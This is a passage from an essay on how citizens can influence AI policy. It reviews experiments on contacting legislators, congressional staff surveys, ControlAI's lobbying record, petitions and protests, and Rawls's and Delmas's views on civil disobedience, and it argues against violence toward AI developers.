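Political scientists have tested in experiments whether messages like the reporter's change how legislators vote. They randomly choose which legislators will hear from constituents about a real bill, then compare those legislators' votes with the votes of the rest. Without random selection, the letters can look more persuasive than they are, because campaigns often write to lawmakers who already lean toward their position.

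### Experiments on real bills

Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University published an early experiment of this kind in 2009. 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a guide for campaigners, explains that he worked with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. He divided 120 state legislators at random into two groups, and the coalition's supporters emailed only the legislators in one of them. Those legislators gave the policy significantly more support in two pivotal votes. *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the EA Forum, puts the difference at 20 percentage points, from an average of about three emails per legislator.

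Each New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, so even three emails could make a difference. The size of the effect is very uncertain, though. If each group had 60 legislators and their votes split about evenly, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 9 points between the groups. The true effect could then plausibly be anywhere from 2 points to nearly 40.

Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, tested whether phone calls from constituents affected legislators' votes on a Michigan bill that would have required every school district to have an anti-bullying policy. They randomly assigned the state's 148 legislators to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill and offered to connect them directly to their legislator. Callers only had to give their name and urge support.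 The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

In Michigan, 65 calls worked no better than 22, though the groups were too small to rule out modest differences. Bergan (2015), in a summary for a London School of Economics blog, suggests that state legislators hear from so few constituents on most issues that a handful of calls may be enough. In Kagan's example the thresholds come at regular intervals, but in Michigan there may have been just one, somewhere below 22 calls. If so, the 60th call made no difference. Nobody tested the effect of a single call.

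Constituents can also influence a vote without contacting anyone. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about their governor's spending proposals before a 2008 special session. They gave half the legislators, chosen at random, the results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote as their constituents wished. Among the rest, votes had almost no relationship to local opinion, according to 50CAN.

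Coppock (2016), in *Information Spillovers*, withdrew an earlier claim that the results had also influenced legislators who did not receive them, after finding a coding error. The corrected analysis gave too little evidence that the influence had spread. So a campaign should not rely on legislators to pass information about local opinion on to their colleagues.

The researchers in the New Mexico experiment partnered with a state newspaper, and the arts reporter's own paper could try something similar by commissioning a poll on AI and sending each legislator the local results. Accurate results could hurt a campaign for a slowdown as well as help it, because a legislator who learns that the district doesn't want one may vote against it.

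Expert argument seems to persuade legislators less than news about their constituents does. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. In one, a disabled veteran well known in the legislature met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him to brief them on bills to help veterans. They were no more likely to co-sponsor the bills. When a legislative staffer gave other legislators the same information, support rose by about 4 points. The other three experiments relied on emails and measured support by counting tweets. That is a rather weak test, since in one of them nobody in either group tweeted. Still, the reporter's main advantage is probably that she votes in the district, and she doesn't need to sound like an AI alignment researcher.

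### From a state legislature to Congress

These results are encouraging, but they come from bills that most people had never heard of. Bergan expects constituents to have less influence on well-publicised issues that divide the parties. The anti-bullying bill had some opponents, including Republicans who thought it would promote gay rights, but it was far less prominent than AI has been since September. The president and several party leaders have already taken positions on AI.

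Members of Congress also receive far more mail. *Writing Your Representatives* reports 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week per member in 2013 and perhaps 3,000 now. Neblo (2025), in written testimony to a House committee, estimates that about one American adult in seven contacts their member in a given year. In a district of 750,000 people, that would be roughly 1,500 contacts a week even if each of those adults made contact only once. Twenty-two calls over two weeks would be about 1% of the total or less, but they could still be most of what an office hears about a particular AI bill.

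*Writing Your Representatives* tries to allow for all this by using smaller effects than the experiments found, adjusting for population, and then doubling the number of messages needed in Congress because offices there are busier. Its model estimates that changing the result of one vote takes about 17,000 messages in a state like Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress, with a range of 810,000 to 17 million for Congress.

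Even on the most pessimistic of these figures, a call's chance of changing the result is 40 times the 1 in 680 million chance that made calling worthwhile in the earlier example. But the model is based on two experiments on two bills, and it applies only to bills that reach a vote.

The gap between 17,000 and 2.2 million messages is a good reason to write to state legislators as well. California, New York and Illinois passed AI safety laws while Congress was still discussing them. A resident of a state with a bill pending could reasonably start with their state legislators.

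### What congressional staff say

There is no comparable experiment on votes in Congress, but there are surveys of the congressional staff who read the mail. The Congressional Management Foundation's *Perceptions of Citizen Advocacy on Capitol Hill* (2011) surveyed 260 staff in late 2010 and asked 194 of them how much various kinds of contact would influence a member who had not yet made a firm decision.

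| Contact with the Washington office | A lot of influence | Some influence |
|---|---|---|
| Visit from a constituent | 46% | 51% |
| Individual letter | 20% | 70% |
| Individual email | 19% | 69% |
| Phone call | 14% | 72% |
| Visit from a lobbyist | 8% | 74% |
| Form email | 1% | 50% |

These are staff opinions, and nobody checked them against votes. Staff have a reason to say that their boss listens to constituents, and the Foundation exists partly to encourage citizens to contact lawmakers. "Some influence" could mean very little. The ranking is more believable than the percentages, because a wish to sound responsive would not explain why staff rated a personal email so far above a form email.

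Who is asking also matters. In an experiment that 50CAN describes, an advocacy group requested meetings with 191 congressional offices and randomly varied whether it called the attendees "local constituents" or "local campaign donors". Senior officials were three to four times as likely to be available when the attendees were called donors. This is strong evidence that being a constituent is not all that counts in getting access to senior officials. Someone who has never donated can still usually ask for a junior staff member, who may be the one working on the issue.

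### Personal messages, form letters and AI

A personal message takes effort, which is evidence that the writer cares. Someone who spends half an hour on a letter may be more likely to remember the issue at the next election than someone who clicks a button. More than half of the staff in the 2010 survey thought that most form messages reached them without the constituent's knowledge or approval.

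Personal messages can also give the office information it lacks. In surveys reported in the Congressional Management Foundation's *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (2017), 91% of staff said it would help to know how a bill would affect their district or state, but only 9% often received such information. For personal stories, the figures were 79% and 18%. The reporter could describe how her newspaper would cope if an AI agent broke into its systems. Her representative is unlikely to have heard this from anyone else.

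Form messages can still work where an office hears from almost nobody. Most of the New Hampshire emails were probably form letters, according to *Writing Your Representatives*. But campaigns have made such messages so easy to send that they no longer stand out. By 2025, people registered opinions online more than 170,000 times for hearings in the New Hampshire House, an average of 179 per bill, according to Citizens Count's *Want to influence votes in the NH House?*. Staff at Citizens Count have heard legislators say that their colleagues disregard these submissions. In Britain, an MP reports in PoliticsHome's *I use AI as an MP* getting more than 500 emails a week, some from template campaigns.

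AI makes this worse because it can imitate effort. Brookings describes a 2020 experiment in which researchers trained GPT-3, an early language model, on students' letters about six political issues and had it write to legislators. The gap between the response rates to the AI's letters and the students' was only 2% overall, with the students' slightly ahead. Models have improved a lot since then, and it would now be easy to produce a thousand different letters, each with its own moving story.

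An office that can't tell which letters are real has reason to discount all of them. Keeping Pace, a newsletter on technology in legislatures, warns that advocacy groups already use AI agents in their dealings with Congress. In the House of Commons, Chi Onwurah has complained of an inbox "flooded with lobbyist spam and by Russian and Chinese bots", according to Westminster Brief's *Technology*. Congressional staff also now use AI to sort constituents' mail, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). If the software reduces each message to a topic and a position, a careful letter may count no more than a form email.

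Contact that is hard to fake is therefore a sensible choice. A visit is best, and for now a live phone call is probably better than an email, even though staff in 2010 rated calls slightly lower. Anyone who writes should include their address so the office can see that they live in the district.

### ControlAI's campaign

The most detailed figures on lobbying about extinction risk from AI come from ControlAI, the British group behind the shutdown amendment NC12. An assessment by lgonza and a co-writer on the EA Forum covers the group's work from December 2024, when it had no parliamentary contacts, to 5 May 2026. By then 125 British politicians had signed ControlAI's statement, which mentions the risk of extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Of the signatories, 93 sat in the Commons or the Lords and 32 in the devolved legislatures.

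About three full-time staff did most of this work, briefing politicians in more than 160 meetings. Roughly 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. That rate excludes people who signed without a meeting, so it isn't 125 divided by 160.

ControlAI also provides a tool for members of the public to write to politicians. Its British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, and the estimate is that these led directly to 5 to 10 signatures. On those figures, the cost of one signature is:

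10,000 ÷ 10 = 1,000 emails, or 10,000 ÷ 5 = 2,000 emails

Sending 1,000 to 2,000 emails would take 167 to 333 hours at ten minutes each, or 33 to 67 hours if the senders used ready-made text and took two minutes. Three people working 160 hours a month for 16 months would put in 7,680 hours, or about 65 hours for each of the other 115 to 120 signatures. Professional briefings were therefore probably a more efficient use of time than carefully written emails, though ordinary people can't easily give briefings, and some emails may have helped bring about a meeting.

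The British rate of one signature per thousand emails is hard to compare with the more encouraging New Hampshire result. The British emails asked national politicians to sign a startling claim about extinction, and many may have gone to MPs who had already signed or firmly refused. The estimate also has no control group, so nobody knows how many of the 5 to 10 would have signed anyway.

Camp and colleagues found that briefings by lobbyists had no effect, while ControlAI persuaded nearly half of the unconvinced politicians it met. One possible reason is that extinction from AI was new to many of them, so they learned more from a briefing. Another is that politicians who agree to such a meeting are already curious. A randomised test could distinguish these explanations, and ControlAI would be well placed to run one.

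The evaluators declare a conflict of interest. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and whose founders include some ControlAI staff, and ControlAI had a chance to comment on their draft. They conclude that ControlAI deserves more funding, and they compare it only with well-known, relatively successful campaigns. The number of signatures is easier to trust than this conclusion, because politicians listed without having signed could object.

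Signatures also don't guarantee a law, and the government has already rejected a power like the one in NC12. The Big Ask, a Friends of the Earth campaign on climate change, is a more hopeful example. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion, and Britain passed its Climate Change Act within three and a half years of the campaign's launch. But by 2005 most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem, and more than 100 organisations had joined the coalition.

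Ministers have more control than backbenchers over what becomes law in Britain, and AI companies meet ministers far more often than ControlAI does. The evaluators counted at least 530 documented ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry representatives outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. The comparison is not quite fair, because ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers, and ministers have ordinary reasons to meet companies that may invest in the country. Still, it suggests that a constituent should ask her MP to raise the matter with a minister, not just to sign something.

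In the United States, ControlAI met 18 members of Congress and staff from over 90 congressional offices in about nine months, with the equivalent of slightly more than one full-time employee. The assessment doesn't measure the results, which is probably the right choice this early.

### Asking other people to write

A citizen who doubts that her own email matters can try to get other people to write too. Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues, in *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, tested this with the People's Vote, a British campaign for a second referendum on Brexit. In the summer of 2019, the campaign emailed a random four-fifths of 119,362 supporters whose MPs had not backed a referendum and asked them to write to their MPs. Of those emailed, 3.4% wrote through the campaign's website, compared with 0.1% of the others. That came to 3,344 extra emails, or about 10 for each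 of the 346 MPs.

On average, a simple request worked as well as one that also said the matter was urgent or told people that their MP disagreed with them. If the reporter's friends respond at a similar rate, she would have to ask about 30 of them to get one extra message, though they would probably respond more often than people on a mailing list because they know her. The experiment did not measure whether any MP changed position, and Britain never held the referendum.

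### The 2026 midterms

Companies with a stake in AI policy spent heavily on the November 2026 elections, backing both sides of the debate over AI rules. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

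The Democrats won large majorities in both chambers, but the result does not show what voters thought about AI, because the candidates differed on almost everything and the ballot gave voters no way to indicate that they cared about AI. A fund's record of winners would not show much either, because a fund that backs favourites will mostly pick winners even if its money has no effect.

The election result changes which lawmakers it makes sense to contact. From January the Democrats will decide which bills get a hearing and a vote. A Democratic committee member who is undecided about AI may be able to move a bill forward, which she could not do in September. Republican members still matter because of the president's veto.

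Voting is still worthwhile, by the earlier calculations, if one candidate would handle AI noticeably better and the race is close. Primaries deserve particular attention because fewer people vote in them, and candidates of the same party may differ on AI even when they agree on much else. But the next election for the whole House is in November 2028, and until then a citizen who only votes will have little influence on national AI law.

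### Agreement and salience

In 2025, Gallup found that 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. But someone worried only about identity theft could agree with that, and agreeing with a pollster takes little effort. Politicians also want to know an issue's salience, or how much it matters to people when they decide how to vote.

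Rob Wiblin thinks the main obstacle is that the public doesn't yet see the dangers of AI as extremely important. In a November 2026 article published by 80,000 Hours, a career advice group, he writes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast. He thinks a good outcome would be much more likely if the issue were extremely important to them and governments knew it. He believes the American government could easily stop the AI race if that were its top priority, because only a few thousand people have the expertise and the chips come from a handful of factories.

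The White House signed its accord with the industry in the same month as Coxon's warning. That timing gives Wiblin's theory some support, though the accord may have been coming anyway. The New Mexico experiment supports a different part of Wiblin's argument, about governments knowing what people want. Legislators there changed their votes when they learned what their constituents thought, even though nobody had made the issue more important to the public.

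Brexit shows that making an issue prominent is not enough to win a change in policy. In 2019 it was the most prominent issue in British politics, and a record six million people signed a petition to stay in the European Union. Yet the Commons rejected a second referendum by 12 votes that April, and the campaign never got one. Opinion on Brexit was closely divided, whereas Wiblin describes large majorities on AI. Those majorities agree that AI should be developed carefully, but it is much less clear that they agree on a ban, a 90-day wait or independent audits. Once AI becomes a leading issue, opponents will campaign on it too, and the agreement could shrink.

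Wiblin's aim of raising the salience of AI is also in some tension with one of the methods he recommends. He wants people to write to, call and visit politicians because they hear so little about most issues, and if Bergan is right, individual contacts have the most influence on those issues. The more salient AI becomes, the less each letter about it is likely to count, though the public as a whole would have more influence.

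Low salience is therefore probably one of the obstacles, and the one ordinary people can do most about. Although the September warnings raised the salience of AI a great deal, Congress had still passed none of the main bills by December. The president and the Republican leaders were also obstacles, and supporters of stronger rules disagreed about what to ask for. A citizen who contacts her representative about a specific bill helps with that disagreement as well as with salience.

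### Making one contact

The evidence suggests a fairly simple procedure:

1. Find out whether your representative has taken a position on the measure you want. Choose an undecided one if you have a choice, and include your state legislators if a state bill is pending.
2. Pick one request, such as support for a named bill, and prepare two or three sentences on why it matters to you and your district.
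3. Ask for a short meeting with the member of staff who handles technology. If you can't get one, phone, and if you can't phone, send an email in your own words.
4. Give your name and address, make the request and say plainly if your concern is human extinction. Bergan (2023), in *Contacting your legislator?*, also advises people to cite their sources.
5. Ask what the representative will do, and write down the date and the answer.
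6. Ask a few other people in the district to do the same.
7. Get in touch again when a vote is approaching, or after about six months, which is the interval Wiblin suggests.

All this might take an hour or two, though a phone call alone takes ten minutes. The callers in Michigan prepared much less, so people don't need to finish reading before they call.

The contact has failed, at least for now, if the office has not replied after a month and a reminder. A friendly reply can also be a failure. In another experiment that 50CAN describes, researchers sent senators letters for and against immigration. The senators were nearly twice as likely to mention their pro-immigration actions when answering a letter in favour as when answering one against. A reply that thanks the reporter for her views on AI and lists the senator's work on innovation may therefore be no sign of support.

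The clearest signs of the representative's position are public. If the representative declines to co-sponsor the bill, votes against it or supports overriding stronger state laws, the reporter should ask why and consider whether her reply could make a difference. If the representative is firmly committed to voting the other way, she would do better to spend the next hour contacting her state senator or persuading a neighbour whose representative is still undecided.

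## Talking, petitioning and protesting: what works and what is permitted

When the arts reporter talks to a neighbour about AI, she has to decide which danger to bring up. Extinction worries her most, but it may be the danger least likely to make her neighbour act.

### Which dangers move people

In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a randomised experiment with 3,467 British adults. The researchers registered their plan in advance, had participants read about different harms from AI, and measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong forum post by a technology founder, reports that environmental harms scored highest, at 100. Job losses scored 58, damage to relationships scored 38, and human extinction scored lowest, at 14.

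The top score is exactly 100, so the index probably rates each harm relative to the most effective one, and a score of 14 need not mean that extinction moved 14% of readers. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention. But signing a petition at the end of a survey is much easier than going to a meeting. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab's request on Manifund for money to run experiments of this kind, lists the risk that messages that work in a controlled setting would fail outside it.

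*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that extinction was the weakest theme, in every demographic group. The strongest themes were jobs and children, so the two studies agree more on which themes to avoid than on which to use. The paper suggests that people push away thoughts of their own death, underestimate exponential change, and see no place for themselves in a story about everybody dying. A simpler explanation is that many people think extinction is unlikely. Both studies came before Coxon's warning, which may have changed how people respond.

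The evidence that anger moves people to act is mixed. Social Change Lab found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Stefan Leach and colleagues analysed 1.2 million posts on X that linked to nearly 25,000 petitions. According to PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online but doesn't always inspire people to sign*, outrage made people share a post more, which brought in signatures, but its direct effect on signing was negative. In McLaughlin's experiment with an imitation petition site (*Change is an emotional state of mind*, 2018), anxiety increased petition-related action and anger did not.

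### A town petition and a London march

The LessWrong post compares two campaigns to show the same pattern outside the laboratory. In February 2026 PauseAI, a group that wants to pause development of the most advanced AI, held its largest protest so far in London, which drew about 300 people. In the same period, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project ended.

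The comparison suggests that people act more readily when a threat is close to home and somebody nearby can remove it. Local officials can often refuse permission for a building, but no single official or company could grant what the London marchers were asking for. The number of supporters alone doesn't explain the difference, since a petition with six million signatures failed to stop Brexit.

But the comparison is a poor test of the extinction message. Signing a petition takes less effort than marching through London in February. The Pennsylvania petition is also a hand-picked success, from a country where more than 800 community groups are fighting data centres. And many of the marchers came for reasons other than extinction. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* describes a coalition that included people worried about labour, democracy and art. PauseAI organised the march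 with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops.

The London protests have also grown. A PauseAI protest in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people. By 21 November 2026, Pause AI UK had drawn roughly 1,000, according to ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026), and several told a reporter they feared human extinction. So the extinction message can bring people onto the streets, though in small numbers for a city of about nine million.

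Stopping a building is also different from governing AI. The residents got what they wanted, but the company can build somewhere else, and the refusal doesn't limit what anyone trains there. In total, local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned American construction in 2025, and delays on that scale might slow the growth of computing power. But they would not let a government see what is happening inside a laboratory or stop a dangerous model.

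### What a rally can do

It is hard to measure whether protests change anything, because large protests tend to happen where many people already agree with the protesters. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) uses rainfall to get around this problem. The conservative Tea Party movement held rallies in 542 counties on 15 April 2009, the day American tax returns are due. Rain keeps people at home, and once the researchers had accounted for how likely rain was in each county, where it rained that day was a matter of chance.

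Dry weather on the day of the rally had lasting effects. In the 2010 House elections, Republicans won about 7% more votes in counties where the rally had stayed dry. Those counties also had 13% more local Tea Party organisers and roughly twice the turnout at the next year's rallies. Members of Congress voted more conservatively after large protests in their districts. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008, and none gave as large an effect.

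Their estimates imply that each additional protester led to about 12 additional Republican votes. That figure assumes that rain affected votes only by reducing attendance. If rain also made the speeches worse and sent people home in a bad mood, 12 is too high. Even at a quarter of that figure, attending a rally would add more votes than casting a single vote.

Madestam and colleagues doubt that the rallies worked mainly by informing politicians about public opinion, since the weather is unrelated to what voters think. The effects were local and did not fade, which suggests that people met at the rallies, formed groups and persuaded others. This fits the advice in 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* to talk candidly about AI with friends, family and colleagues, because people take cues from those they trust.

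An AI march is unlikely to have the same effect as the Tea Party rallies. Those drew at least 440,000 people in one day, with a major party ready to benefit and an election 19 months away. The November AI march in London was about the size of one average Tea Party rally, which drew 815 people. But a small rally can be worth attending if the people there exchange phone numbers and meet again.

### Radical groups and moderate ones

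Some AI protesters break the law, and others worry that this will discredit the whole movement. The evidence is mixed on how a movement's most extreme groups affect its moderate ones, which social scientists call the radical flank effect.

In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The study had no comparison group of people unexposed to the campaign, so other news could explain part of the change.

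Experiments control for this but use invented or simplified cases. *The Radical Flank* reports two experiments in which people read a fake newspaper article about a movement that was nonviolent, violent or a mixture. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the first experiment and reduced support for the radicals in the second. *They're going too far* reports an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, in which moderate climate activists gained public support when they distanced themselves from radical ones.

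Radical tactics can also damage the cause. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by the sociologist Robb Willer and colleagues in which conservatives read about anti-abortion activists blocking the entrance to a clinic. Their support for the movement fell, even though conservatives generally oppose abortion. The researchers think an extreme protest is less likely to change opinions about a cause that people have debated for decades. Few people have settled opinions about superintelligence, so extreme protests may do more harm to the AI campaigners' cause.

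*Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that PauseAI does not allow civil resistance or direct action, and that two activists who wanted to use them became friends through PauseAI and went on to a separate group, Stop AI. If the Austrian result applies to AI, the separation between the groups may help PauseAI, but it is not an argument for breaking the law on PauseAI's behalf. Nobody has measured the effect of Stop AI's protests on support for AI laws.

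### Campaigning on electricity bills

Suppose a company plans a data centre in the reporter's district. Her neighbours worry about their electricity bills, while she fears what the company will train there. Talking about bills would be more persuasive. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) reports public concern about the effect of data centres on electricity prices, power cuts and water. Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, reports an experiment in which negative messages about AI's energy use increased support for regulation.

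There is a decent case for letting her campaign on bills, because the problem is real and nobody has to give all her reasons every time she speaks. A doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking may mention the price of cigarettes. The reporter may even owe her neighbours a reason like this, if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a state should not restrict people because of controversial estimates. The LessWrong post adds that narrow campaigns can lead to broad laws. In Britain, concern about what social media showed children helped produce the Online Safety Act, which ministers and the regulator keep extending.

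The two fears call for different remedies. If the company agreed to pay for its own power station, the neighbours would have what they wanted and could stop campaigning, but the reporter would have gained nothing. If she then asked them to keep fighting, they could fairly complain that she had used them. Even without saying anything false, she would be misleading her neighbours if she let them believe that they all wanted the same thing. The philosopher Sissela Bok, in *Lying* (1978), asks whether a deception could be defended in public to reasonable people. A plan to use people's worry about their electricity bills to recruit them for a campaign they have not heard about probably could not be defended that way.

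So the reporter can ask herself whether she would drop her objection if the bills stayed low. If she wouldn't, she may still talk about bills first, but she should mention her other reason before she asks anyone to join her. She may lose little by doing so. According to Neuroscience News, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found in three experiments with 10,800 people that headlines about catastrophic AI made readers more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. The LessWrong post argues only against mentioning extinction in the first sentence, so she can follow its advice and still mention it in the second.

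Honest campaigners also have to avoid claiming more certainty than they have. Two days after Coxon resigned, a member of the public started Resistbot's *Enact AI Regulations Now!!*, a petition to Congress that 1,577 people have signed. It tells lawmakers that Coxon gave a probability of more than 10% in his warning that people building AI think it might kill everyone before 2030. But the 10% was Hubinger's estimate. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that the estimate covered the next decade, which runs to 2036.

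This innocent-looking mistake makes the danger seem more immediate than either source does, and a congressional aide could find it in a minute. A more careful version would be: "A senior safety researcher at Anthropic puts the chance of extinction above 10% within ten years. Other experts put it much lower, and nobody knows." This is less frightening but still gives a lawmaker a good reason to act.

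### When breaking the law is justified

Rawls, whose natural duty of justice might require the reporter to phone Congress, also wrote the most influential account of civil disobedience. In *A Theory of Justice* he defines it as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. The people who do it accept the legal consequences, which shows that they respect the law in general. He sets three conditions for it in a society that is nearly just:

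- The injustice is serious and clear, such as a denial of basic liberties.
- Normal appeals to the majority have failed, although people made them in good faith.
- If several groups have equally good grounds to disobey, they limit what they do so that together they don't undermine respect for the law.

He adds that even people who meet these conditions should disobey only if it is a sensible way to advance their cause.

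AI risk fits the first condition poorly. Rawls wanted civil disobedience to target injustices that the majority could recognise once somebody pointed them out, such as a law that stops a minority from voting. Reasonable people disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous, so a protester cannot assume that the public already shares the principle she appeals to and has merely failed to apply it.

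The philosopher Candice Delmas is more permissive. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), she argues that under unjust conditions people can have a duty to resist, and sometimes to break the law. She bases this duty on the same grounds that philosophers usually give for obeying the law, such as justice, fairness and the duty to rescue people in danger. Unlike Rawls, she thinks that secret or offensive disobedience can be justified. Her limits include choosing the least harmful course that could work and respecting others' basic interests.

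Delmas's argument from rescue fits AI best. If a No Trespassing sign stood beside Singer's pond, everyone would ignore it to save the child, but it is much less obvious what a trespasser at an AI company would save. The duty to rescue also has limits, so even if a reporter is permitted to break the law, she isn't necessarily obliged to. The duty may require ten minutes on the phone, but two weeks in jail would be a great deal to demand of someone with a job and perhaps a family.

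### The blockade of OpenAI

Stop AI wants a permanent international ban on AI development. On Saturday 22 February 2025, some of its members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the protesters refused a police offer to let them continue on a public pavement a few feet away.

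One of them, the retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, was the first member of the group to stand trial in the city. According to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026), she planned to rely on the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. Her lawyer subpoenaed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to testify about the risks, but the court threw the subpoena out. The AI researcher Stuart Russell did testify for her. In June 2026 the jury convicted her on four charges.

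Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the judge then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business over free speech concerns. Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days, of which she was due to serve seven, and ordered to stay 20 yards from the building. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* says she is believed to be the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest.

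The jury could have believed everything Russell said and still convicted her, because California's necessity defence requires an emergency, a reasonable belief that the act was needed to prevent the harm, and the lack of any adequate legal alternative. Padlocking one door at a weekend could not have prevented human extinction, and she had a legal alternative a few feet away. American courts have long been sceptical of such defences. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court refused the defence to protesters who had disrupted a tax office over American policy in El Salvador, partly because they could always have petitioned Congress.

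The blockade is easier to justify as civil disobedience than as a rescue. It was public and nonviolent, and Kaufmyn said before the trial that she was willing to accept the consequences. Civil disobedience succeeds by persuading people, and it can have a reasonable chance of doing that even if it stops no work and has no clear prospect of solving the problem. But because the protesters are imposing on other people, they need some evidence that the blockade will persuade anyone and that a lawful protest would not do as well. There is little such evidence here. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to attend the press conference before Kaufmyn's first day in court, although her imprisonment later brought wider coverage.

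The blockade also does badly on Rawls's second condition. Normal appeals had hardly begun, and some of them were about to work. In February 2025 ControlAI had been lobbying British politicians for about two months, and less than a year later California had a law on frontier AI in force. Rawls does allow exceptions in extreme cases, but a protester who said she couldn't wait because she expected catastrophe within months would need a confidence about timing that nobody could justify. After the sentencing, Kaufmyn said that the group was turning towards City Hall, because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies".

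In August 2026 students sat in at OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington, where police arrested 13 people, according to Common Dreams' *Stop Stealing Our Future* (2026). The office was a better match for their complaint, which was about the company's influence over politicians. The same conditions apply to their sit-in, including whether a permitted rally outside would have conveyed the message as well.

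### Hunger strikes

A hunger strike on public ground is usually legal and mostly harms the person fasting. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, who helped found Stop AI, began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, started another outside Google DeepMind in London. Morgan reports that several publications covered the strikes but neither company responded.

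A protester using the name Elliot Callender began a new hunger strike outside Anthropic in November 2026. Davis's *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening Outside of Anthropic’s* lists the demands, including that Anthropic stop developing AI and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Callender told Tom's Hardware (*Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*) that a strike of more than 40 days would be bad publicity for the company.

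Bad publicity might win a meeting or a statement, but it is very unlikely to make a company that has just sold shares to the public give up its business. Callender has set limits on how far their health may decline, which is wiser than promising to continue until Anthropic agrees. Someone who risks permanent injury for a demand that will almost certainly fail is sacrificing a lot for attention they could probably get in other ways.

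Trazzi's later protests made a smaller demand. He led nearly 200 people through San Francisco in March 2026 and about 400 in July. Their only demand, quoted in Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026), was that each company's chief executive publicly commit to a pause "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". A company could agree to this without falling behind, because it would have to stop only when its rivals did. Several chief executives backed a slowdown that September, though nobody knows whether the marches influenced them.

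### Why violence fails

Violence against people who build AI fails all of these tests. Rawls does not count it as civil disobedience because threatening people is incompatible with trying to persuade them. He allows for militant resistance in a deeply unjust society, but not in one where opponents of AI can vote, march, sue and stand for office. Delmas does not rule out all violence, but an attack on an engineer would violate the engineer's most basic interest, and less harmful options are plainly available.

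Nor is hurting an AI engineer a defence of others. Most people accept force against an attacker when nothing else will stop an imminent attack. The engineer is not attacking anyone, and hurting him would not stop the work, since his employer would replace him and keep the code. It might well make things worse by driving research into secrecy and giving politicians a reason to treat every critic of AI as a threat.

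Violence can't be justified by multiplying a tiny chance of preventing extinction by eight billion lives. That calculation leaves out the chance that the attack makes extinction more likely, and there is no good reason to think that chance is smaller. The same reasoning could excuse almost any crime, which strongly suggests that it is flawed. The victim also has a right not to be attacked, regardless of the result.

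The campaign groups reject violence. PauseAI forbids even peaceful law-breaking, and Stop AI describes its protests as nonviolent. But a loosely organised group cannot guarantee what each member will do. In December 2025 a Stop AI member disappeared after San Francisco police warned that he might be a violent threat to OpenAI. When Gazetteer SF asked Kaufmyn about him, she used the event's livestream to ask him to get in touch, saying that everyone could "learn from our past mistakes" and go forward together.

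### When the most confident person acts

Even well-meaning people who judge carefully can do harm if each of them decides alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). It arises when any one of several people could, acting alone, take a step that affects everyone. The person who acts will usually be the one who thinks most highly of the plan, and that person's opinion is more likely than the others' to be mistaken.

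Suppose 50 activists independently consider a stunt that would in fact damage their cause. Each judges well and has only a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it would help. The chance that at least one goes ahead is:

1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 92%

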